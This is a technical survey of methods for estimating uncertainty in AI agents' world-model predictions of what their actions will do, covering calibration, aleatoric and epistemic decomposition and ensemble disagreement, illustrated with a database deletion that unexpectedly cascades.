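# Uncertainty estimates for an agent's predictions of what its actions will do

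## What does an agent predict before it acts, and what would it mean to bound the error?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as moving a robot arm, clicking a button on a web page, or running a command on a database. Many agents forecast the result of an action before they take it. The forecast comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current situation and an action. Some wrong forecasts lead to irreversible damage, so researchers have developed methods that attach a warning, or an error bound, to each forecast. These methods are useful if they warn when the forecast is wrong and the error does harm.

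Researchers use "world model" to mean different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that video researchers may judge a world model by how its frames look, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether it improves performance on a task. The paper separates the world model, which predicts what an action will do, from the agent, which chooses the action.

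In the basic loop, the agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the outcome, and the agent then carries out the action or changes it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In one, the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best. In the other, the world model predicts the outcome of an action the agent already favours, and a judge compares that outcome with the goal and accepts the action or sends it back for revision. Both depend on a consequence prediction, a statement of what a given action will bring about. An agent can also chain these predictions into an imagined rollout, in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

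Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents choose at every step between trying an action in the real environment and trying it in a simulator. For the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Error bounds help when an agent acts sensibly on a false prediction, so they would not have helped here, where the predictions were accurate.

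### Two families of world model, and what counts as an error in each

Learned dynamics models predict numbers, which may be the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, the pixels of a video, or a latent state, a vector that a neural network computes as a compressed description of the scene. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the latent kind, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 public datasets of robots handling objects. A separate, fixed network turns each camera image into a grid of feature vectors. The model predicts the features of the next frame from the past features, the robot's position and the actions. The planner is given a picture of the finished task and searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted final features are closest to those of the picture. On a real robot arm, the largest version succeeded in 67% of grasping trials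 and 27% of pick-and-place trials.

Prediction error in this family is a distance between states. Zholus and colleagues take a recorded sequence of actions, have the model predict nine steps, and compare the predicted features with those of the frames the cameras recorded. They use the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates. Versions of the model with lower average error also planned better. The curve they fitted to the error levels off at about 0.2 on real-robot data, so more computing power alone would not bring the error to zero, but training on longer rollouts lowered that limit.

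An average over many recordings does not show which individual predictions are wrong. RoboJEPA doesn't show this either, because it is deterministic and gives one prediction for each input, with no estimate of the error. Its planner computes the distance from the predicted state to the goal, but no one can measure the distance from the predicted state to the real one until the robot has moved. Even when that distance is small, the error can still be harmful. When Zholus and colleagues turned the rollouts back into images, the smaller versions of the model blurred the contact between gripper and object, which takes up little of the image but determines whether the object falls.

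The other family consists of language models, which predict text, such as the next web page, the state of a file after an edit, or the output of a tool. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that write machine-learning programs, where every real test requires a slow training run. The model takes as input the program, the list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the terminal output, including any error message and the program's validation score (its score on data kept aside for checking).

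An error here is a mismatch between the predicted outcome and the actual one. Two texts can describe the same event in different words, so measuring error requires a rule for what counts as a mismatch. Ko and colleagues used a second language model to judge the terminal output, and its judgments agreed with human labels in 96.7% of cases. For the validation score, they accepted a relative error of up to 5%. By these rules, MLE-World's predicted terminal output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs from tasks it was trained on, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they prompted. On three tasks that were not in its training data, MLE-World's figure was 53.3%.

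Databases allow a stricter comparison. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, write each change as a table, a column, an old value and a new value. They count the changes that appear in both the predicted list and the real one, and divide by the number that appear in either list. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls with every change the model missed or made up.

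Some language world models predict the whole next state, and others predict only what the action changes. Li and colleagues note that predicting only the changes suits web pages, which run to thousands of words while a click alters a few elements. The drawback is that a list of changes implies that everything else stays the same.

### A deletion that also removes the invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete all customer accounts closed before 2020. The agent drafts a command, and its world model predicts that running it will remove 1,240 accounts and change nothing else. The command does remove 1,240 accounts, but it also deletes their invoices, because the database has a cascade rule that deletes rows in other tables when they refer to a deleted row.

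This is a harmful misprediction, a wrong consequence prediction that leads the agent to take an action whose real outcome is harmful. The cascade rule makes the error hard to catch because it lets the command succeed. IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option* explains that without such a rule, a database by default refuses to delete a row that other tables refer to. The command would then have failed, and the agent would have had a reason to look again.

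The reply then appears to confirm the forecast. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, responds to a deletion with the word DELETE and a count of rows. When a user on its mailing list asked why it had returned "DELETE 1" after a cascade removed five more rows, Johnston explained that the count excludes rows deleted through a cascade. The agent in the example would therefore read "DELETE 1240" and, if it tracked its accuracy by comparing forecasts with replies, would record this forecast as correct. Several methods of estimating uncertainty learn from past errors, but they cannot learn from an error that was recorded as a success.

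Real business software behaves like this on a larger scale. Gupta and colleagues built their test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one of their cases, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. One workflow then lowers the employee's clearance level, which triggers another that takes equipment away, but the agent sees only messages that its commands worked. The language models consistently predicted too few changes and missed important side effects. They also confused the readable names of records with the database's unique identifiers, which accounted for 73.5% of errors. GPT-5.1 reached the goal in 22% of tasks when it saw only the tools' replies, but did so without breaking a constraint in only 2% of tasks. With a log of every change in the database,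 these figures rose to 32% and 14%.

The loss of the invoices was predictable from a rule in the database's own definitions, so the world model's error came from gaps in what it had learned or read, not from randomness. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting changes in invented databases, with and without the relevant business rules in the prompt. Four leading models of early 2026 had an IoU of about 10% without the rules and 38 to 42% with them. When the models had to look up the rules themselves, they reached about 30 to 32%. Reading the rules helps a great deal but still leaves most predictions incomplete.

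IoU measures the size of an error, which is a poor guide to its harm. If each of the 1,240 accounts had two invoices, the command would remove 3,720 rows, of which the prediction included only 1,240. IoU, counting rows rather than single fields, would be one third. If the accounts had only ten invoices between them, IoU would be 0.99, even though those ten might be the only record of what the company's largest debtors owe.

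### A score, a probability and a bound

An uncertainty score only has to rank predictions, with higher scores for those more likely to be wrong. In MLE-World, the model begins its output with the type of error it predicts the program will end in, or a marker for no error. The probability it gives to this choice serves as its confidence, and the uncertainty score is derived from it. Ko and colleagues sorted their 1,700 programs into fifths by confidence and found that accuracy rose with confidence. They let the agent skip the real run when confidence was high enough, which cut execution time by 30 to 40% with broadly the same performance. They chose the cut-offs, between 0.50 and 0.83, using trial runs, and describe the uncertainty score as "not a formal confidence bound".

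MLE-World's confidence score is about how a program ends. For the account deletion, the equivalent would be the probability that the command finishes without an error message. The command does finish without one, so high confidence would be justified but would give no warning about the invoices.

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC requires each prediction to be labeled right or wrong. When errors vary in size, as distances between states do, researchers use rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the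 errors and runs from −1 to 1. If four predictions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by score and 1, 2, 4, 3 by error, Spearman's correlation, the most common version, is 0.8.

AUROC gives every wrong prediction the same weight. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong predictions, and 99 of them get higher uncertainty scores than all the right ones. The other is its prediction about the account deletion, which gets a lower score than all the right ones. AUROC is still 0.99, even though the deletion erased the invoices.

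Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, so if 200 predictions each carry a 10% chance of error, about 20 turn out to be wrong. A company can weigh a calibrated 2% chance of losing its invoices against the cost of having an employee check the command, which it can't do with a score of 0.7 on an arbitrary scale. But a calibrated method may still be unable to tell good predictions from bad ones. MLE-World's terminal output was wrong for about 22% of the new programs. A method that gave every one of them a 22% chance of error would be well calibrated on that collection, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

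An error bound is a set of outcomes, or a radius around the predicted state, that is supposed to contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which it does. If the sets contain the true outcome in 930 of 1,000 cases, coverage is 93%. Some methods guarantee minimum coverage, such as 90%, under assumptions about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

Making the prediction sets large is an easy way to get high coverage. The set "anything may happen to the database" covers every case but doesn't help with any decision, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage. A guarantee of 90% coverage on average also allows 100 misses in 1,000 cases and doesn't restrict which cases those are, so all of them could be deletions that set off a cascade.

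Whoever builds the bound must also decide which effects count as part of the outcome. The set "between 1,200 and 1,300 account rows removed" covers the true number, 1,240. But if the same forecast were written as a list of affected tables, with accounts as the only entry, it would count as a miss because the invoice table also changed.

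## Is the outcome unpredictable, or does the model not know?

An agent that is unsure whether a deletion will set off a cascade can find out by reading the database's definitions first. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned and more data could remove it. A payment service that drops one request in ten at random creates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and would remain even with more data. An agent about to call that service can only accept the risk, prepare to retry or choose another action.

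A single probability does not show whether the outcome is unpredictable or the model lacks knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% from very little data. They add that the source of the uncertainty might not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. It matters when the agent can look something up or ask someone, because those steps take time and only help if there is something to find out. Business databases often do have something to find out, since models predicted changes far better once Nair and colleagues gave them the business rules.

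### Splitting the variance and the entropy

The standard ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty compare the predictions of several models. The models may be an ensemble of separately trained networks (the next section covers how to train an ensemble and how well it works). In the theory, the models are all the parameter settings that remain plausible after training, weighted by their plausibility.

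For numerical predictions, the split is the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | θ])

Here y is the outcome and θ is the choice of model. The first term on the right is the average of the models' predicted variances and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their mean predictions and counts as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models predict how far a cup will slide when a robot pushes it. One predicts 10 cm and the other 14 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average variance is 1 cm², the variance of the means is 4 cm², and the total is 5 cm². Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, so a gentle trial push would probably reduce it.

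This split misses disagreement about how large the spread is. If both models predict 12 cm, one with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the other with 3 cm, the average variance is 5 cm² and the epistemic term is 0, although the models disagree about how risky the push is. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each model instead outputs a list of values that traces its predicted distribution. The epistemic part is the variance across models at each place in the list, averaged over the list. In this example, assuming bell-shaped distributions, the epistemic part is 1 cm² and the aleatoric part is 4 cm², which still add up to 5 cm².

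For predictions in categories, such as "damage" or "no damage", the usual measure is entropy. If p is the probability of damage, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the prediction is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the decomposition as:

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

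The left side is the total entropy, which is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero exactly when all the models give the same prediction.

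Suppose five models each give the probability that an action does damage:

| | All five give 0.5 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of damage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |

In the right-hand column, each of the four confident models has an entropy of 0.14 bits and the undecided one has 1 bit, which averages to 0.31. A warning based on total entropy would be the same in both columns, but the mutual information differs. The agent should look for evidence of which models are wrong in the right-hand case, though there seems to be no such evidence to find in the left-hand one.

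That reading of the left-hand column can be wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two classes that overlap when a model has one feature and may separate when it has a second, which turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. Suppose half of the databases in the training data had a cascade rule, and the five models were trained on the commands but not the definitions. They would all give 0.5 however long they trained, and mutual information would be zero. But in any one database the deletion either always cascades or never does, and the definitions would show which. So the claim that more data would not remove the uncertainty is true only of more data of the same kind.

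Agreement is even less reassuring when all five models give 0.02. Total entropy is then 0.14 bits and mutual information is zero, even if the real outcome is damage. (A later section takes up errors that all the models have in common.)

### Making the split for a language model

A company that deploys a language model usually runs one set of parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that the mutual information is then zero by construction, so the formula assigns all the uncertainty to chance, even where it comes from missing knowledge. Training several large models would be very expensive, so one substitute is to give a single model several different sets of worked examples in its prompt and treat the results as an ensemble. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* on questions that human annotators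 had marked as ambiguous or clear, and the aleatoric term averaged 0.13 for both groups.

Hou and colleagues vary the input instead of the model. A language model writes several clarifications of a request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might be that "this country" means the US. The model then answers each clarified version several times, and answers with the same meaning are grouped. The method calculates the same two terms as before, with the clarification in place of θ, which swaps what the two terms mean. Mutual information between answer and clarification now measures ambiguity, which Hou and colleagues class as aleatoric, and the average entropy that remains after clarification represents what the model doesn't know.

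For example, the request "delete the old customer accounts" could mean accounts closed before 2020 or accounts with no orders since 2020. If the two readings are equally likely and the model predicts a different definite number of deletions for each, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from ambiguity. The agent should ask the user which reading is right, because searching the database won't reveal it.

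Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries, its AUROC for identifying ambiguous questions was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative. The AUROC rose to 0.90 with clarifications from the dataset's annotations, so much of the remaining difficulty was in thinking of the right clarifications. An agent faces the same difficulty, because an interpretation it doesn't think of adds nothing to the ambiguity score.

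The method assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, but an action's consequences can also vary by chance. For the payment service that drops requests at random, predictions would vary between success and failure under every clarification, and the method would count this variation as missing knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also criticizes the ambiguity term, because answers depend on both the model's knowledge and the request's ambiguity. A gap in knowledge can therefore look like ambiguity or hide it. That paper estimates ambiguity from the interpretations themselves, without generating answers.

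Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterated prompting in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* to target epistemic uncertainty directly. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes the method as asking the model a question, putting its answer into the prompt, and asking again. If the question has several correct answers and the model has learned them, putting one in the prompt should not change how often it gives the others. If the model is guessing, its next answer tends to depend on the one in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between successive answers. For a model that gives each of two answers half the time, the score is 0 if the second answer is independent of the first, and 0.53 bits if the second repeats the first 90% of the time.

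A model that has firmly learned something false also scores 0, because it ignores the answer in its prompt. There is little evidence that the method works for commands and programs. Sharma and David adapted it to generated code, treating two programs as the same answer if they behave alike. They describe the correlation between uncertainty and correctness as strong in their abstract but weak in their introduction.

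### Objections to the two-way split

Average entropy is supposed to measure the uncertainty that would remain after endless data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that models trained on limited data can only estimate this, and that the estimate can be far off. For example, a world model with no experience of cascades might give equal weight to every probability of damage between 0 and 1. The average probability is 0.5, so total entropy is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all those probabilities gives 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. By this calculation most of the uncertainty is chance, but reading the definitions would remove the whole bit. The estimate is worst when the model has seen little data, which is when an agent most needs to know whether to check.

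Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) find in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose training has ruled out every model except two, one that gives damage a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. A third group of researchers measures it by how far the input lies from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

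Methods also fail to separate the two terms in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. An agent can't use two scores that rank cases in nearly the same order to decide which cases call for checking the database and which call for a different action.

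Their objection about agents goes further, because an agent can change what it knows while it works. A chatbot's remaining uncertainty is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, if one considers only what it has read so far, but reducible, and therefore epistemic, if one allows for the question it could ask next. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's argument about engineering that the label depends on which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. Lin and colleagues describe the same blurring for unreliable tools, where noise in one reply counts as chance at that moment, but the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query.

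Kirchhof and colleagues still find the terms useful for deciding what training data to collect, provided that researchers define them each time. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace them with a measure based on the agent's decision. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it takes the best action given its current beliefs. The measure this gives depends on the task and the loss. It is the variance if the agent must predict a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the agent must give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

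Suppose that in the account deletion, losing the invoices would add 100 hours of work and holding the command back would add 1 hour. At a 2% chance of damage, running the command adds an expected 2 hours, so it is better to hold it back and add 1. If the agent reads the definitions first, it holds the command back only in the 2% of cases with a cascade rule, which adds an expected 0.02 hours. Reading therefore saves 0.98 hours. At a 50% chance, reading saves only 0.5 hours, because the agent still has to hold the command back half the time. Ranking the two cases by entropy reverses their order, since entropy is 0.14 bits at 2% and 1 bit at 50%.

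This approach needs an estimate of the possible losses, which may be hard to get, and it still depends on the model's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether the model can be trusted, and that only comparing its predictions with real outcomes can. But for an agent about to act, how much a check would reduce the expected loss is a more useful question than whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

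### Instructions that leave something out

Kirchhof and colleagues treat underspecified instructions as a separate source of uncertainty, as when a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Better training does not solve this, because only the user knows which country they mean, but asking them might. Hou and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, class this uncertainty as aleatoric. The source of the uncertainty matters in practice because an agent needs to consult the user about an unclear request but the database about an unknown rule.

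An unclear request is also different from an uncertain consequence. Once the agent has drafted a command, its effect on the database does not depend on what the user meant. A world model could predict that effect perfectly and the deletion could still be a mistake, because the user wanted different accounts removed. Even a clear request to delete accounts closed before 2020 can erase the invoices. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. When an agent is unsure which action to take, current methods cannot distinguish an agent that doesn't know the right action from one that has several right actions to choose from.

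*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests a revised split between uncertainty about the request and uncertainty about the action. At each step, Matsnev prompted the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, then choose an action, then rate its confidence that the action makes progress. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev compared this with two methods that use a single confidence rating, one of which keeps past ratings in the agent's history.

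The tests used a simulated web shop and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with 100 tasks for each method. In half of the tasks, Matsnev had removed details such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. If the agent asked about a missing detail, it received the full request and continued the task. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tasks where the agent asked that were underspecified, and recall is the share of the underspecified tasks where it asked.

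Averaged over five language models, the split raised F1 in ALFWorld to 0.68, from 0.39 with a plain confidence rating and 0.50 with remembered ratings. In the web shop, it raised F1 to 0.46, from 0.18 and 0.21. Because half the tasks were underspecified, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The split barely beat that in ALFWorld and fell well short of it in the web shop, where only one of the five models did better. Accuracy, which penalizes needless questions, averaged about 68% in ALFWorld and 49% in the web shop, where random guessing would do as well. GPT-5.1 asked in only about a tenth of the underspecified shopping tasks.

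Splitting the rating also lowered the average success rate across all the tests, from 28.6% with the plain confidence rating to 27.0%. For GPT-5.1 on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev attributes this to the agent using its reasoning to consider whether the request was clear. The household results suggest that a separate rating for the request can carry some information, but neither rating is a forecast of what an action will change.

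### Outcomes the model cannot represent

Both decompositions assume that one of the models being compared could be right. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate a failure of this assumption with a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. More data reduces uncertainty about which line fits best, but even the best line is wrong. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric, because no other straight line would reduce it, and others call it epistemic, because a curved model would. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) distinguishes approximation uncertainty, which concerns the gap between the learned model and the best model of its type, from model uncertainty, which concerns the gap between that best model and the best predictor of any type. Disagreement among models of one type reflects only the approximation gap, so it can vanish even when no model of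 that type is right.

Whether the total still gives a warning depends on how the model is wrong. Suppose a pushed cup is equally likely to stay on a table 80 cm high or fall to the floor, and the models can only predict bell curves. With enough data, they all predict a mean height of 40 cm and a standard deviation of 40 cm. The epistemic term is zero even though the cup never ends up at the mean height, but the large variance shows that something is uncertain. A world model for databases that can list changes only in the tables a command names cannot assign any probability to the loss of the invoices. Five such models would all predict that 1,240 accounts will be deleted and nothing else will change, so both terms would be zero.

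## Does disagreement among several world models track their error?

An ensemble of world models gives several forecasts for the same action, and the standard uncertainty score for learned dynamics models is how far those forecasts differ. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rationale, which is that the models converge to the same prediction where they have data and differ where they don't. But training only pushes the models to fit the data. It doesn't make them disagree wherever they are wrong. Only experiments can show whether they do, and the results are mixed.

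### Building an ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the usual method, deep ensembles. It trains several networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the networks end up with different weights and can make different predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

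Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². For an observed value y, the training loss is, up to a constant:

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes a large predicted variance. The second penalizes errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. If the errors for some kind of input are typically 2 cm, the loss is lowest at a variance of 4 cm², so the network learns how much the outcomes scatter around its predictions.

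Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) brought this design to world models with PETS, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Five networks each take the current state and an action and predict a bell curve for the next state. PETS also trains each network on its own resampled data, made by drawing N times at random with replacement from the N recorded transitions, so each network sees about 63% of the distinct transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made their results worse, but it remains common. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls the resampled version particularly successful.

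To choose an action, PETS proposes many sequences of actions and simulates each one from 20 copies of the current state. At every step, each copy moves to a state drawn from the prediction of one of the five networks. PETS averages the predicted rewards over the copies, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. On a simulated running task, it needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two algorithms that learn without a world model. In three of four tasks, it beat versions that had only one network or no variance output. So an ensemble helps planning, but these results aren't evidence that disagreement tracks error, because PETS averages over the disagreement and doesn't use it as a warning.

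Five full copies of a large world model would take a lot of compute, so researchers often add an ensemble of small networks to a single large model. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) adds five small networks to an existing world model, each predicting the model's next latent state.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five models predict that a pushed cup will slide 10, 10, 10, 10 and 15 cm. The variance of these predictions is 4 cm², and the maximum pairwise distance, between the two most different predictions, is 5 cm. If the fourth model's prediction changes from 10 to 15 cm, the variance rises to 6 cm² but the maximum distance is still 5 cm. Adding models to the ensemble can increase the maximum distance but never reduce it, so a warning threshold chosen for five models may be too low for ten.

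Both measures ignore the variances that the models predict. A divergence compares the whole predicted distributions. For two bell curves, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is:

log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

The earlier pair of models both predict 12 cm, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 cm. The variance of their means is zero, but their divergence is 0.65. The drawback is that the divergence depends heavily on the predicted variances. Forecasts of 12 and 12.1 cm have a divergence of 0.005 if both standard deviations are 1 cm, but 50 if both are 0.01 cm. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Berger and colleagues use a symmetric variant, the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence.

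Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared such measures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Several methods train the agent inside a world model and subtract a penalty from its reward where the model may be wrong. In theory the penalty should reflect the distance between the predicted and the true distribution, but computing that distance requires the real environment. Each method therefore used its own substitute, and there had been little comparison between them.

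Lu and colleagues used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They trained models on recordings of one control policy and tested them on recordings of others. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and replayed the model-generated steps from those policies in the true simulator. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each score and the squared prediction error.

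| Score | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, overestimated policies | Hopper, overestimated policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Maximum pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance any model predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

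The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it includes both the disagreement between the means and the variances the models predict. It did best or tied for best in every column. The KL divergence was nearly useless, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its dependence on how well each model estimates its distribution. The largest predicted variance doesn't compare the models at all, but it ranked errors almost as well as the measures that do. For HalfCheetah, every useful score did clearly worse on the overestimated policies, where a warning matters most. (A later section explains why planning tends to find such errors.)

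They also tested whether the scores could identify the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble variance had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.27. Average precision is the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the errors. Random warnings would score about 0.01, so the ensemble was far better than chance, but most of its warnings would still be false alarms.

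Outside robotics, *A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment* (2026) also reports a positive rank correlation between error and disagreement among three separately trained models that predict how metal sheets deform in a press. The paper cautions that the disagreement scores are not calibrated intervals.

### Familiar actions and random ones

The correlation can disappear when the actions change. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* with five versions of PreJEPA, a latent world model that predicts what a camera will see. They share a fixed image encoder, but their predictors started from different random weights. The task was Cheetah, a simulated runner like the one Lu and colleagues used. Vakalis measured error as the distance between the predicted image features and those of the real outcome.

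For actions from a policy trained on the task, which resemble those in the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). For random actions it was 0.027 (interval −0.029 to 0.080). Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less like the training data. These correlations were measured within each group of actions, so disagreement could still be higher for random actions overall. In that case, it would flag all of them as unfamiliar without showing which forecasts were wrong.

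An obvious remedy is to add a term for how far a case lies from the training data. Vakalis gave this distance and the disagreement equal weight, which improved the ranking slightly for PreJEPA, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula to three runs each of two other kinds of world model on the same task. The rank correlation fell from 0.776 with disagreement alone to 0.756 with the combined score for TD-MPC2, and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Distance alone did much worse, at 0.521 and 0.140. The losses are small and concern one formula and one task, but a correction that helps one kind of model needs new tests before anyone uses it with another.

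Disagreement among models can correlate well with feature error without capturing what matters for the task. Vakalis ran pairs of different actions from the same starting point and checked whether the models predicted the resulting difference in the runner's torso speed after five steps. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than assuming the action makes no difference. A simple readout of speed scored about 0.39 on the real final images and between −0.005 and 0.064 on the images that the five PreJEPA models predicted.

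All five models shrank the effect of the action towards zero. Disagreement does not reveal an error that they all make in the same direction (a later section covers why this happens). For LeWorldModel, the scores were between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming no effect. Its predicted changes in the features as a whole still pointed in roughly the right direction, so a general measure of feature error could have made these forecasts look acceptable.

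Disagreement among language models has a similar limit. *Wrong Together* (2026) uses several models to predict how groups of people will answer questions. Disagreement between the models identified bad estimates of differences between groups with an AUROC of 0.87. For estimates of the absolute level of an answer, the AUROC was 0.16 lower. One likely reason is that subtracting one group's estimate from another's cancels any error that is the same for both, including errors that all the models make. The remaining errors are more often ones on which the models differ.

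### Errors in the right order but of the wrong size

Setting a penalty or a safety margin requires an estimate of how large the error might be. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested whether disagreement provides that estimate in RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. RWM-U has five members and penalizes a policy's reward by their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their mean predictions. Singh used the published model and the ten 20-second recordings of the robot's states and actions released with it.

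Over forecasts of up to 100 steps (two seconds), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Some of that correlation could arise because later steps tend to have larger errors. But disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did, so it carries information beyond the step number.

Disagreement was usually much smaller than the error. If it were a correct standard deviation for bell-shaped errors, about 68% of errors would fall within it. Only 16% did for a single step, and 4.6% at 100 steps. To reach 68%, disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger for a single step, 31 times larger at 100 steps, and 42 times larger at 368 steps. Giving the penalty more weight can correct for a constant factor, but a single weight can't correct for one that grows with the length of the forecast.

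Singh traces the shortfall to several causes. Each of the five members shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can differ only in what they predict from the same internal state. When Singh trained fully separate networks instead, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8, though these ensembles also had more parameters. The published code also gives every member the average prediction as its next input, which keeps their forecasts from diverging. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

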